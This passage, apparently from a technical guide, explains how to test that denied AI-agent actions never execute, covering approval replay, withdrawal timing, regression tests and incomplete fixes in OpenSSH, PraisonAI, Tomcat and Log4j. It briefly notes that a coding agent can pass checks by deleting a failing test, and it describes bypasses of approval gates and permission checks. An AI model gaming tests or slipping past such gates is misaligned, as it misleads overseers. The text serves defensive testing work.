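The replay test uses an approval once, creates the file again with a new token and submits the same approval a second time. The test passes only if the new file survives. Ordinary software can cause a replay without any attacker. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph restarted a step from the beginning after a pause for approval, so an effect from before the pause happened twice. Three other frameworks kept the completed work and didn't repeat it.

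A lost reply creates a similar risk. In a test by He and Yu, a mock target applied a change and then returned an error. Their gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and treated the approval as used, so it refused the retry even with a new request number.

To test whether two simultaneous requests can both use one approval, a tool that appends a line to a file works better than one that deletes a file. Deleting a file twice leaves the same disk as deleting it once, but a second append adds a second line, so the test can require exactly one new line. No new line would mean that the approval never worked. To force the worst order, the test pauses each request after it has read that the approval is unused, then releases both. If the system reads and marks the approval in one atomic step, the second request can't reach that pause.

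He and Yu had many clients compete at once instead of using pauses to force a particular order of events. In 6,560 attempts, with 32 or 128 clients competing for each of 82 approvals, exactly one client won each approval. In another test, through the whole gateway, 32 simultaneous calls produced one change and 31 refusals. Repeated trials like these sample many orders of events, including some that nobody thought to force, but they can't guarantee that the dangerous order occurred.

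The changed-target test has two forms. In one, the agent submits Ana's approval with a different path. In the other, the request stays the same, but the test replaces the file or redirects a link in its path before the deletion. A gate that compares only the text of the request will pass the first and fail the second.

He and Yu's twelve boundary tests include the first form. They use a scripted agent that has turned malicious and an action that takes a server out of service. The gateway rejected requests with a changed server, changed arguments, an altered approval or an approval meant for another gateway. It rejected each one before marking the approval as used, so a rejected attempt couldn't use up a legitimate permission. The tests ran on one computer with a mock target, so the results don't cover real cloud services or crashes.

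In one of the twelve tests, He and Yu intended the harmful action to succeed. They gave the gateway an overly permissive policy, and it issued a valid approval for an undesirable shutdown and carried it out. They conclude that "exact binding cannot repair a policy that authorizes the wrong action". The guarantee still held, and the fault was in the policy, as it is when a policy names the wrong directory.

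### When the action is already under way

Suppose Ana withdraws her approval after the gate sends the deletion to a remote file server but before the server carries it out. Designers disagree about whether this deletion counts as denied.

He and Yu's implementation makes dispatch the cut-off. Their gateway checks permission one last time before it sends the request. Once the request is sent, withdrawing permission can't recall it. They point out that a later cut-off would require the target to enforce the permission condition when it makes the change, which many targets can't do. For instance, a company that sends email through an outside provider may be unable to cancel a message that the provider has accepted.

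Khan takes the opposite view, from the operator's side. Once the caller sees that a run has stopped, the run should have no further effects, and an effect counts as executed only when the tool can no longer revoke it. All six frameworks Khan tested failed this standard in at least one configuration, because a tool's effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same happened in Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, with a task that never reported back while it ran. An otherwise identical task that sent regular signals received the cancellation and changed nothing. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so Khan doesn't count it as a broken guarantee.

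*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also puts the cut-off at the effect, but relaxes it when one service holds the approvals and another holds the resource. The approval service then issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. In the test with the artificial clock, withdrawing approval at tick 11 didn't stop the reservation from working at tick 12. *CONTINUITY* refuses in the same situation because it rechecks the original approval at the end. But it allowed a change to version 8 of a record using a permission for version 7, which the other design refuses.

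| Last moment at which a withdrawal counts | What the system needs | If Ana withdraws between dispatch and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | One shared record that puts withdrawals and dispatches in order | The deletion may go ahead |
| Expiry of a reservation | Single-use reservations and closely matching clocks | The deletion may go ahead until the reservation expires |
| The effect | A target that checks permission and makes the change in one atomic step | The server refuses, or the withdrawal waits until the deletion is over |

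The guarantee as stated fits the last row best. A system with an earlier cut-off can still satisfy it if the policy applies withdrawals only to calls the gate hasn't yet sent, but Ana should know about this weaker promise before she relies on the withdraw button. Developers also have to choose the cut-off before they write the test, because it determines whether the same run, with the same file missing at the end, passes or fails. For a file on the agent's own machine, the strict rule requires little more than a lock. For a remote service that can't check permission itself, dispatch may be the latest enforceable cut-off, and the interface should then report a late withdrawal as "possibly too late" instead of "cancelled".

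## How does one discovered failure become a permanent test?

Suppose Ana finds that `report.txt` has disappeared from `/scratch-archive`. The log shows that the nightly job asked to delete it and that the gate allowed the call. The policy denies deletions outside `/scratch`, and `/scratch-archive` is a different directory. But the gate checks only that a file's path begins with `/scratch`, not that the directory's name ends there.

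The repair takes a minute. But if the developers do nothing else, somebody who rewrites the gate next year may make the same mistake, and the developers won't find out until another file goes missing.

### From the incident to a failing test

The developers first reproduce the failure where it can't do any harm. They start the nightly job on a disposable machine, put a dummy file in `/scratch-archive`, and have a script instead of the model submit the tool call from the log.

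Next they reduce the case. The real job listed several hundred files. They remove half the list, check whether the forbidden deletion still happens, and repeat until one call for one file is left. The small case runs quickly and shows which circumstances matter. Here the time of day and the length of the list don't affect the failure.

Developers then run the test on the old code, where it has to report a violation. If it passes, it hasn't reproduced the failure, and if it is inconclusive, something in the set-up is broken. Those who already have the fix are often tempted to skip this step, but a test that has only run on repaired code may be passing because it never reached the code that was fixed.

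They correct the comparison only at this point, then run the test again. The file in `/scratch-archive` must remain, and the positive control, a permitted deletion in `/scratch`, must still succeed.

### The narrow test and the wide test

So far the test covers one file name on one path. The guarantee covers every location outside `/scratch` on every path, so the developers widen the test. In the pseudocode, `run_test` is the earlier test, but it now takes the location of the protected file as a second argument.

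```
narrow_test():
    result = run_test(nightly_job, "/scratch-archive/report.txt")
    require result == "no violation observed"

wide_test():
    places = distinct(
        "/scratch-archive/report.txt",            # the reported case
        similar_names("/scratch"),                # /scratch2, /scratchpad ...
        random_places_outside("/scratch", 200))
    for path in [session, nightly_job, helper]:
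        for place in places:
            result = run_test(path, place)
            require result == "no violation observed"
    require distinct_cases_run == 3 * size(places)
```

| Later change to the software | Narrow test | Wide test |
|---|---|---|
| A developer restores the old comparison | Fails | Fails |
| A developer replaces the fix with a list of forbidden directories that contains only `/scratch-archive` | Passes | Fails at `/scratch2` |
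| The helper agent starts calling `delete_file` without the gate | Passes | Fails |
| A developer adds a fourth path that bypasses the gate | Passes | Passes until somebody adds the path to the list |

The wide test must not use the gate's own code to work out which locations lie outside `/scratch`, because it would then leave out the locations that the gate gets wrong. Instead, it can create new directories elsewhere on the disk and put its files there, so that they are known from the start to be outside `/scratch`.

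The narrow test is still worth keeping because when it fails, the developers know at once which incident has come back. A failure at a random location in the wide test takes some investigation, so that test should print each location that fails so that someone can add it as another fixed case.

A test meant to cover many cases can also end up covering fewer without anyone noticing. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), the release notes for a widely used remote-login program, lists a fix to a test that should have tried every key-exchange algorithm (a method for agreeing on encryption keys) but had been trying the same one repeatedly. The last line of the pseudocode guards against this by counting distinct cases.

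### Where the test runs

With 200 random locations and three paths, the wide test requires more than 600 runs. At two seconds each, that takes over 20 minutes for every change, which is too slow for most teams. Teams can divide the testing between different levels of the software.

A test can pass most of the locations directly to the gate's decision function, which takes a proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny". The function needs no files and no waiting, so the test can try thousands of locations in a few seconds. The faulty comparison was also in this function.

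A test of the decision function can't show whether each path calls it, so each path keeps its own test, which covers only a few locations. A final test runs on the whole system, installed with the configuration users will have. It can reveal, for example, that the installer left out the policy file. If this test is too slow to run on every change, it has to run before every release.

### A flaw that came back after fourteen years

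The history of OpenSSH shows why a test on the right path may still miss a returning failure. Its records document one security fix from its introduction to its loss, although OpenSSH has no AI agent and no gate of the kind described here.

If somebody connects to an OpenSSH server and doesn't log in within two minutes, a timer interrupts the server, and a short routine called a signal handler ends the connection. The timer can interrupt any operation, so the handler may call only functions that are safe to run at any point. On most Linux systems, writing to the system log isn't safe, because it can allocate memory while the interrupted code is halfway through doing the same.

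In 2006 Mark Dowd reported that the handler had such a flaw, now known as CVE-2006-5051. OpenSSH's *release 4.4* lists the fix, and CERT/CC's *OpenSSH contains a race condition vulnerability* (2006) located the problem in a logging operation before login. The fix put a condition around the logging code so that the compiler included it only on systems with a safe way to log. On other systems, the handler exited without logging.

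The condition disappeared in October 2020. OpenSSH's developers write it for the operating system OpenBSD, then merge their changes into a "portable" version for Linux and other systems. Only the portable version needed the condition, because OpenBSD has a safer logging function. OpenBSD's change log for 16 October describes a revision to the logging code that passed each log function the file and line that had called it. Miller, who merged the revision, writes in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* (2025) that two lines specific to the portable version got lost in a change of about 500 lines. Other developers review nearly all substantial changes before they enter OpenSSH, but nobody reviews them again after the merge.

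The flaw, now called CVE-2024-6387, affected versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1. The security company Qualys reported it in May 2024 to the developers, who released a corrected version on 1 July. According to Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), the flaw lets someone who hasn't logged in run code with full control of the machine. In the laboratory, this took six to eight hours of continuous connections to a 32-bit system.

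OpenSSH had a test that ran the vulnerable handler even before the 2006 fix, though Ullrich (2024), in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, drew the usual lesson on the day of the release that old flaws return when developers don't add tests for them. In January 2004, Kumaresh (2004), in *OpenSSH*, reported that timed-out connections still took up connection slots and kept other users out. Three weeks later, the developers added the test for that symptom, quite possibly in response.

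OpenBSD's *login-timeout.sh* (2005), for example, sets the login time limit to ten seconds and allows only one connection that hasn't logged in. It opens a connection that never logs in, waits 15 seconds, and then tries to connect normally. The test passes if this second connection succeeds. The 2021 version of the test, from when the flaw was present, makes the same check.

This oracle checks whether the place became free. The handler normally ends the connection whether or not the condition is missing, so the result would almost always be the same. Repeating the test would hardly have helped. Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit the vulnerable moment, even though it timed its connections to do so. With a 15-second wait each time, 10,000 runs would take nearly two days.

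OpenBSD's change log for the test has no entry between February 2005 and May 2013, so the developers didn't extend the test when they fixed the flaw in 2006. If the suite had another test for the handler, that test didn't stop the affected releases.

A test of the underlying invariant, that the handler calls only functions that are safe to call at any moment, would not depend on timing. It could run the handler once in a special build that records every function call, and fail if the unsafe logging function appears. If run on the portable version, this test would probably have failed as soon as Miller merged the change. It would have correctly passed on OpenBSD.

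The official description of the 2006 flaw would have been a poor basis for a test. It says that an attacker might be able to run code "if GSSAPI authentication is enabled", referring to an optional login method. Solar Designer (2024), in *Re*, points out that a Red Hat analyst had already established in 2006 that this condition was wrong. A developer who copied the condition into a test would have examined code unrelated to the flaw. Reducing the failure by experiment guards against this error.

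In *Announce*, Miller (2024) offered users a small patch that restores a condition around the same lines. The main release went further by moving the logging out of the handler into another process, where it runs in normal sequence. When developers can remove a hazard altogether, they rely less on a test that somebody has to maintain.

### Tests that stop reaching the fix

A test written to catch a specific bug can become useless even if nobody edits it. In *UCov*, Abou Assi, Zaraket and Masri (2014) describe a program that recommends dismissing employees whose next salary would exceed $200,000. A faulty version uses "at least" instead of "more than", so it also recommends dismissing someone who would earn exactly $200,000. The test for this bug uses an employee who earns $170,000 and has sales of $4 million, which bring a raise of $30,000 and a next salary of exactly $200,000.

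Later a developer adds a rule that nobody with sales above $3 million is dismissed. The test still passes, but the new rule produces the answer, so the program never reaches the salary comparison. If the old mistake returns, the test will still pass. Abou Assi and colleagues also construct a test suite that executes every statement and branch of the program but still misses the returned bug.

A real case occurred in NanoXML, a program that reads XML files. A fix in a later version mattered only when a certain loop ran at least twice. When the bug's own test ran on that version, the program stopped with an error before the loop had run twice, because of an unrelated change to the way it opened its input.

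The same thing could happen to the narrow test for `/scratch-archive`. If a developer added a rule against deleting anything from a directory whose name ends in `-archive`, that rule would block the test's call, and the faulty comparison could come back unnoticed.

UCov attaches to each test a description of the steps the program must execute, such as "this loop runs at least twice", and raises an alert if they don't occur. A simpler version for a gate is to log which rule refused a call and require that it was the rule about `/scratch`. This ties the test more closely to the code, so a developer who renames the rule will have to update the test. The wide test reduces the problem without that extra maintenance, because the new rule doesn't cover `/scratch2`.

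### Making the test permanent

Most teams use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests each proposed change. A failing test protects the guarantee only if the repository's settings make it a required check, which blocks the merge until the test passes. The OpenSSH case suggests running the test again on the merged code, for every version that users receive.

CI services often show a green result when a test didn't run, for instance because somebody marked it "skip" or renamed its file. To prevent this, the team can keep a list of required safety tests and block the merge if any of them is missing, skipped or inconclusive.

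Someone other than the person who wrote a change should approve any edit it makes to these tests, the list, or the CI settings. This matters more if a coding agent writes the change, since deleting a failing test is an easy way to get a passing result. *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows how easy it can be to remove a check. When Meiklejohn no longer wanted one in his own project, he used ordinary edits to delete the CI job, a local copy of the check, and the matching rule in his agents' instructions. Only the setting that made the check compulsory needed an administrator to change it.

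A saved baseline can weaken a test even if nobody edits the test. tddf, a small testing tool, saves the current results and then blocks only changes that make them worse, so that "pre-existing failures don't break the build". This helps a team that starts with a hundred known defects. But if somebody saves the baseline while a denied deletion still executes, the tool won't block later changes for that violation. tddf's instructions are to save the baseline from a version known to be good. A safer test of the guarantee fails whenever a denied action executes, whatever the previous version did.

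### When the policy changes

Suppose the team decides to let the agent also delete files in `/tmp`. A test that requires every deletion there to fail will now block a legitimate change of policy. A guarantee is lost if a deletion happens while the policy still forbids it.

One kind of test reads the policy in force, picks actions that it denies, and checks that they have no effect. Such tests adapt automatically to the new rule about `/tmp`, but they also adapt to mistakes in the policy. If a typing error changes the permitted directory from `/scratch` to `/`, the policy no longer denies any deletion, and the test passes because there are no denied deletions to check.

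The other kind of test fixes the answer in the test itself, for example that the agent may never delete anything in `/home`. It catches the typing error, but somebody has to edit it after every intentional policy change. It makes sense to use policy-reading tests for most rules and fixed answers for the few actions that no foreseeable policy should allow. A policy-reading test should also fail if it finds no denied actions.

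When a test's fixed answer has to change, whoever changes it should record the reason, so that readers can check it years later, and submit the edit for review together with the new policy. The OpenSSH developers removed half of `login-timeout.sh` in 2017 because, as dtucker (2017) explained in *upstream commit*, that half tested the server with a security feature turned off, and OpenSSH was dropping the option to turn that feature off.

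### Ready-made tools

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has a project for turning known agent failures into tests. Its *Agent Security Regression Harness* describes a Python program that lets developers write scenarios, state the expected security outcome as policy assertions, and run the scenarios locally or in CI. The program records a trace of each run and produces results that other software can read. The planned scenarios include unsafe tool use and bypassed approvals.

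The project is at an early stage. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates version 0.1.0 to 17 May 2026, and much of the project's own description is in the future tense. OWASP states on the package page that the harness is meant to catch known classes of failure, and that it is not a scanner or a guarantee of security. The harness gives a team a common format and a way to run the tests, but the team still has to supply the forbidden deletion, a disposable file and a positive control, and make sure the assertion checks the disk as well as the trace.

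Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a software vendor's tutorial, starts with finding the failure. A program writes attack messages and sends them to an agent, a language model judges each reply, and the developer saves one of the findings as a permanent test. This takes much less work than writing scenarios by hand. But the reply doesn't reliably show whether a denied action executed, so the saved test must check for that instead.

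### What permanent tests cost

If every incident adds a test and nobody removes any, the suite gets slower each year. Unreliable tests are worse, because developers learn to ignore them. A 2014 OpenBSD change added another pause to `login-timeout.sh` for slow machines, and its log entry called the test "a sorry mess of race conditions". *Call for testing*, a mailing-list thread about OpenSSH 8.9, contains a log in which this test failed while the flaw was present. The server had refused the normal connection because too many others were open. Either a stuck handler or a slow computer might have caused this, and the log doesn't show which.

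Many teams rerun unreliable tests until they pass. For a test of the safety guarantee, this is acceptable only if the result was inconclusive, and never if the denied action executed.

Each test also needs a short description of the incident that led to it and the invariant it checks. Without one, a developer who finds a test for `/scratch-archive` ten years later, when the people who understood it have left, can't tell whether it is still needed.

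Meiklejohn makes the strongest case for deleting checks. He had built a merge gate, a CI check that decides whether a code change can be merged. His coding agents had to declare which files they would change and how risky the change was, and riskier changes also needed proof that the tests had passed. In the last hundred CI runs, about a week's work, the gate blocked four changes, and the ordinary tests blocked the same four for the same reasons. No change touched files outside the declared ones. Every update from the main branch invalidated the proof, so the agents had to run the tests again, sometimes five or six times for one change. He concluded that a check must catch failures that other checks miss, and must be less of a burden than the failures it prevents.

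A safety test can be useful even if it never fails. Meiklejohn could see that his gate added nothing because it mostly repeated tests that ran elsewhere. A test for denied deletions should pass for as long as the guarantee holds, so even several years without a failure doesn't show that it is redundant. Without the test, the guarantee could be lost unnoticed. Reviewers can see when a change touches too many files, but a missing check for forbidden calls has no symptoms until one arrives. OpenSSH's developers didn't learn of their missing check for more than three years.

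Meiklejohn's first question still applies, and developers can answer it without waiting for an accident by removing the location check from a copy of the gate and seeing which tests fail. They can delete the narrow test for `/scratch-archive` if a faster test always fails when it does and also shows which incident has returned.

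## Why can a fix to one path leave another path unprotected?

A fix changes particular lines of code, but the guarantee covers every path. Suppose the developers have repaired the nightly job and its regression test passes. The helper agent may still carry out a denied deletion. It may have its own copy of the code with the same defect, which nobody repaired, or it may have been safe until the repair changed something it relied on.

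*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that took several patches to fix, treats these as separate problems: incomplete fixes and fixes that introduce bugs. They are easy to confuse, because either way a path is open after a release that was supposed to close one. Running the same test on the versions before and after the fix tells them apart:

| Path | Before the fix | After the fix |
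|---|---|---|
| The reported path | Violation | No violation observed |
| A sibling path that the fix missed | Violation | Violation |
| A path that the fix broke | No violation observed | Violation |

Repeating the original failure tests only the path that was fixed. Developers also have to look for sibling paths that the fix missed, by searching for code that resembles the old, faulty code, and for paths that the fix broke, by checking everything that depends on the lines they changed. The study therefore recommends checking that the original attack no longer works, that normal functions still do, and that the fix hasn't introduced new defects.

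### The path that PraisonAI's fix missed

PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents, can load extra tools from a file of Python code, and loading the file runs the code. Its developers fixed a flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-40287, by checking that the operator had switched the feature on. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, they added the check to two files but missed a third that loads tools in the same way. This unprotected path ran every time PraisonAI executed a "recipe", one of its ready-made workflows.

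Garware tested the reported path and the sibling path at three versions, using harmless planted code and leaving the operator's permission switched off:

| PraisonAI version | Reported path | Sibling path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Anyone who replayed only the reported failure at version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the flaw was fixed. The missed path has its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334, so Garware isn't alone in regarding it as a vulnerability. Both paths ran the planted code when the operator's permission was switched on, which shows that the test reached them.

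Garware also examined the packages that users install and found that the check first appears in 4.5.140, although the advisories list 4.5.139 as the version with the original fix. A team that relied on the advisories and installed 4.5.139 would have believed it was protected when its package lacked the check.

Garware ran the test program in fourteen scenarios to check whether it could give wrong results. In two, the test setup was working, and the program had to find a violation in a vulnerable version and none in a repaired one. In ten others, something was broken, such as a failed control, a missing entry point, an empty record or the wrong software version, and the program correctly reported "inconclusive" each time. The last two involved markers left over from earlier runs, which the program also handled correctly. These results make it unlikely that a broken test produced the table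 above, though Garware doesn't claim to have covered every possible fault.

The study also includes five comparisons of versions before and after a fix, in three other frameworks:

| Component | What must hold | Violation in | No violation observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, expression evaluator | Expressions can't reach dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, file tools | Reads and writes stay in the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
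| Langroid, tool dispatch | Only an authorised sender can start a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Reads stay in the permitted directory | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer | Writes stay in the permitted directory | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

These five tests vary the input on the reported path, so they provide no further evidence about sibling paths. For the evaluator and the dispatch code, Garware also sent messages through Langroid's normal message handling and got the same verdicts. In the CrewAI test, version 1.11.0 still wrote outside the permitted directory, although other databases had inferred that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe. The official record names no fixed version.

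The evidence for missed paths comes from one case. Garware chose the frameworks by hand and doesn't estimate how common such cases are. The PraisonAI test calls the loading functions directly, so it doesn't show that an attacker could reach them through a running server. Garware ran every test, nobody has independently reproduced them, and Garware also discovered one of the Langroid flaws. Garware deliberately didn't test another PraisonAI path with the same effect, which was publicly known but still unfixed.

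### Missed paths in other software

The same kind of mistake is well documented outside agent frameworks. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, describes a fix that developers applied to several file systems but not to tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Another fix was made in the kernel but never reached one release of Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The study advises developers to check other places that call the same code, similar functions, parallel subsystems and downstream versions.

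A case closer to the running example involves deletion. Apache InLong, a platform for moving data between systems, had an access-control flaw that became public in 2023. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that a sibling path for forced deletion had a flaw with the same root cause, and that the official patch for it came out only on 22 June 2026. The study found this second flaw because some language models, when asked to repair the first, also protected forced deletion without being told to check it.

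*SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems repair flaws that expose sensitive information, attributes 62.1% of failed repairs to incomplete removal of the exposure. In nearly four fifths of those, the AI system reached the relevant code but left a gap. For Keycloak, a program that manages logins and permissions, one generated patch added an identity check that never ran on the path that gave unauthorised access. For Agno, a patch rejected some symbolic links but left sibling upload paths without enough protection. A reviewer who looks only for a sensible check would probably approve both patches.

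Replaying the original failure is still worthwhile. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, found 94 advisories for which the original demonstration of the flaw still succeeded on the version listed as patched. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, but the demonstration also succeeded on the latest releases of two packages, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000.

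### A denial that held only in the interface

A program's interface and its server can be two paths to the same effect. Administrators of Amazon Quick, an AWS service for analysing business data, can use custom permissions to deny users access to its AI chat agents. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) reports that Jason Kao, founder of Fog Security, found that only the user interface enforced these denials. He denied chat agents to a whole account, then sent a question directly to the server as an ordinary user, and an agent answered it.

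The server did not check whether the user had permission. A test that opened the interface and found the agents blocked would have passed. AWS received the report on 4 March 2026 and had installed a fix everywhere by 12 March, after which the server refused requests from users without permission.

AWS rated the severity as "none" and didn't notify customers. It later stated that no customer data had been at risk. Kao objects that administrators relied on a restriction that didn't work. He saw no access across customer accounts, which limits the harm, but by this guarantee's definition a denied action had executed. Only the custom permissions could have blocked it, because AWS's general access policies don't control individual features inside Quick.

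### How a fix can break a safe path

The following example is constructed. Suppose the check is in `delete_file`, so the session, the nightly job and the helper all pass through it. Ana reports that the session deleted a file after she had withdrawn her approval. The record of approvals is in the session's code, so a developer moves the whole check there:

```
before:
    session(path):      delete_file(path)
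    nightly_job(path):  delete_file(path)
    delete_file(path):  if denied(path): refuse
                        otherwise: remove(path)

after:
    session(path):      if denied(path) or withdrawn(path): refuse
                        otherwise: delete_file(path)
    nightly_job(path):  delete_file(path)
    delete_file(path):  remove(path)
```

The session now has better protection than before, while the nightly job and the helper have none. Nobody edited the job's code, so its developers may not even see the change. The existing tests don't reveal the problem either:

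| Test | Result after the change |
|---|---|
| The session refuses a deletion after Ana withdraws approval | Passes |
| The decision function `denied` gives the right answers | Passes |
| The nightly job clears old files from `/scratch` | Passes |
| The nightly job can't delete a protected file | Fails, if anyone wrote this test |

A change to a shared function's return value can have the same result. Suppose `check(path)` used to raise an error for a denied path, which stopped whichever program had called it. A developer wants the session to explain refusals to the user, so `check` now returns "allow", "deny" or "ask" instead:

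```
session(path):      if check(path) == "allow": remove(path)

nightly_job(path):  check(path)
                    remove(path)
```

The developer updated the session but not the job, which still stops only on an error and so ignores the "deny". Similarly, if the developer adds a setting that makes `check` log violations without blocking them, and turns it on by default, every caller that doesn't specify the setting loses its protection.

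One easy precaution is to rename the function whenever its meaning changes. Any caller that still uses the old name then stops with an error, and somebody has to decide what that caller should do. This can cause an outage, but it doesn't silently allow deletions.

### Two documented cases

A fix to Apache Tomcat, a widely used Java web server, removed protection. Tomcat servers can work as a cluster and exchange messages, which a component called EncryptInterceptor can encrypt. In March 2026 the developers fixed a weakness in its default encryption method. Thomas (2026) announced on the project's behalf, in *CVE-2026-34486*, that this fix made it possible to bypass the component.

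*If decryption fails, the message goes through anyway*, an article by the IT company Everywan, traces the error to one line. Before the fix, when Tomcat couldn't decrypt a message, it logged an error and dropped the message. The fix moved the line that passes messages on for processing, so Tomcat still logged the error but then processed the message. HeroDevs, a software support company, gives the same account. Engineers call the old behaviour failing closed and the new behaviour failing open.

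The flaw affected only the three versions that contained the original fix (11.0.20, 10.1.53 and 9.0.116). The developers corrected it on 30 March by moving the line back. On 4 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

The error was in the path a message takes when decryption fails. A healthy cluster rarely uses this path because its servers share a key. A positive control with a correctly encrypted message would have passed, and so would a test that the new default encryption was stronger. To catch the error, a test had to send a message that the server couldn't decrypt and check that the message had no effect.

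Spring's *CVE-2025-22234* (2025) describes a fix that damaged a different component, as in the constructed example but unlike the Tomcat case. A fix to the password encoder in Spring Security, a Java library for logins and permissions, broke a defence in the component that checks logins. That defence prevents attackers from learning anything from how long a login takes. Tests that covered only the password encoder could easily have missed the damage.

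Adding a protection can also create a gap. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions behind the software that runs an agent's tools, drawing mainly on the author's own program, Crewroom. In one failure it lists, a step meant to tighten a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach) follows a link and adds the link's target to the permitted locations. Joshi recommends writing an attack test for every new protection.

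Joshi also tests ordinary work after each security change. In one case, a change that hid credential files passed a security review but stopped some projects from reading settings files they needed. Users may respond to such a fix by switching off the protection.

### Why unused paths matter

Developers have little reason to spend time on an unused path. The running example might contain an old function that empties directories without checking the policy. Nothing has called it for years, so it deletes no files. But a changed setting, a failure elsewhere or a new feature can bring it back into use, and the person responsible may not know it lacks a check.

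A fix can miss a path that is open only in some configurations, as happened in Log4j, a Java library that many programs use to write logs. In December 2021, its developers released version 2.15.0 to fix CVE-2021-44228, a flaw that let attackers run code on affected machines. On 14 December, Grabowski (2021) announced in *CVE-2021-45046* that the fix was incomplete in certain non-default configurations. A test on the default configuration would not have revealed this.

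The announcement rated the remaining flaw as moderate, 3.7 out of 10, because it appeared only to let attackers make a service unavailable. A later entry in the security company Rapid7's database gives it a score of 9 and lists remote code execution in some environments. A remaining gap can therefore be serious even if it requires an unusual configuration.

Testing every configuration is rarely possible, since ten independent on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations. Developers can begin with the settings that change where or whether the gate runs. They also have to decide which configurations the guarantee covers. Garware found that earlier Langroid releases let expressions reach dangerous functions in a "trusted" mode. He didn't count this as an incomplete fix, because the earlier fixes concerned only the default mode, but a later advisory classified the behaviour as a vulnerability.

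Recovery from a failure can also run code that normal operation doesn't reach. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a repaired payment workflow that researchers checked again with a formal model. When the workflow recovered from a failure, a helper function recorded a payment before the improved check could reject it. The workflow then declined the payment and flagged it for a manual refund. This path was already faulty before the repair, which improved it but did not fully fix it. A test that only confirmed the rejection would have missed the record already written.

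At the trading company Knight Capital, a new feature reactivated old code. The case closely resembles the running example, except that it involves neither an AI agent nor a security fix. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post that quotes the regulator's findings, says that Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had filled the original order.

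In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, this left a function of the order-routing program defective. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that nobody retested the code. The defect had no visible effect for seven years because Knight no longer used the function.

In 2012 the developers reused Power Peg's old switch for a new feature. Zof AI, a software company, recounts that the new code reached only seven of the eight servers. On the remaining server, the switch still activated Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked. A test that started Power Peg and checked that it stopped after filling one order could have caught the defect in 2005. If Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server, the switch could not have activated it.

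### Comparing the remedies

Developers can route every path through one shared gate, delete paths they don't need, or write a test that lists every path and fails if it finds one that isn't on the list. The three remedies deal differently with the failures described above:

| Remedy | If a sibling path has the same defect | If a later fix breaks a path |
|---|---|---|
| One shared gate | A repair to the gate covers it | The mistake may affect every path at once |
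| Deleting unused paths | The path no longer exists | The path no longer exists |
| A test that lists every path | The path needs its own denial test, which fails | That path's denial test fails |

### One shared gate

A second PraisonAI case supports using a shared gate. An advisory had named four functions with the same flaw. According to Rapid7, the developers added a check to three of them, but not to the fourth or to two neighbouring functions with the same pattern. The dispatcher, the shared code that passes requests to such functions, didn't validate their arguments, and the original advisory had already identified this as a root cause. A check there could have covered all of these functions and any added later.

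This is how a program achieves complete mediation in practice, but the shared gate needs more information than a check written for one path. For example, it needs to check whether somebody is available to approve a deletion, which is information that the session has and `delete_file` lacks. In Joshi's solution, every message that starts work carries a mark showing whether a person sent it. If the mark is missing, the software acts as if nobody is there and refuses anything that would need approval. The drawback is that developers have to change every caller and redesign scheduled jobs to run without needing approval.

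The gate also tends to grow. If all the rules are in one function, their order affects the result, so a reviewer has to read the whole function, as Joshi points out. A chain of named steps is easier to read, but developers still have to preserve the order when they change the chain. Numerical priorities are more flexible but easier to get wrong.

A mistake in a shared gate can affect every path, so each change to the gate requires a broad test. Joshi stores the gate's decisions for thousands of combinations of tools, rules and settings in a table, then compares them after every change. Someone has to approve each difference. In the constructed example, the table would still look correct if it covered only the decision function, so it doesn't replace a test that sends a denied action through the nightly job.

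A shared gate covers only the effects that pass through it. Joshi describes sandboxes that restrict separate commands but not the agent software's built-in file tools, so a built-in tool can read a file that a command can't. Crewroom has a similar gap and doesn't meet Joshi's rule that stored login credentials must be unreadable to every tool.

The other checks can stay when the decisive check moves to a shared gate. The session can still check a deletion early to give Ana a quick explanation, just as Quick's interface can hide an agent she isn't allowed to use. But the gate should still block the deletion if somebody removes the early check, and a test can confirm this by sending the request directly to the gate.

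### Deleting the path

According to Rapid7's entry, Log4j's next fix, version 2.16.0, removed the feature that looked up values inside log messages and disabled by default the Java interface that attackers had used to load code. With the feature gone, developers no longer had to find every configuration in which a check might fail.

Removing an old path hurts anyone who still needs the feature. Developers can record calls to the path for a while before they remove it, but a month of records probably won't include a job that runs once a year. Recovery code is especially hard to judge, because a path that has never run may be the one someone needs after a disk failure. In such cases it is safer to keep the path and test it.

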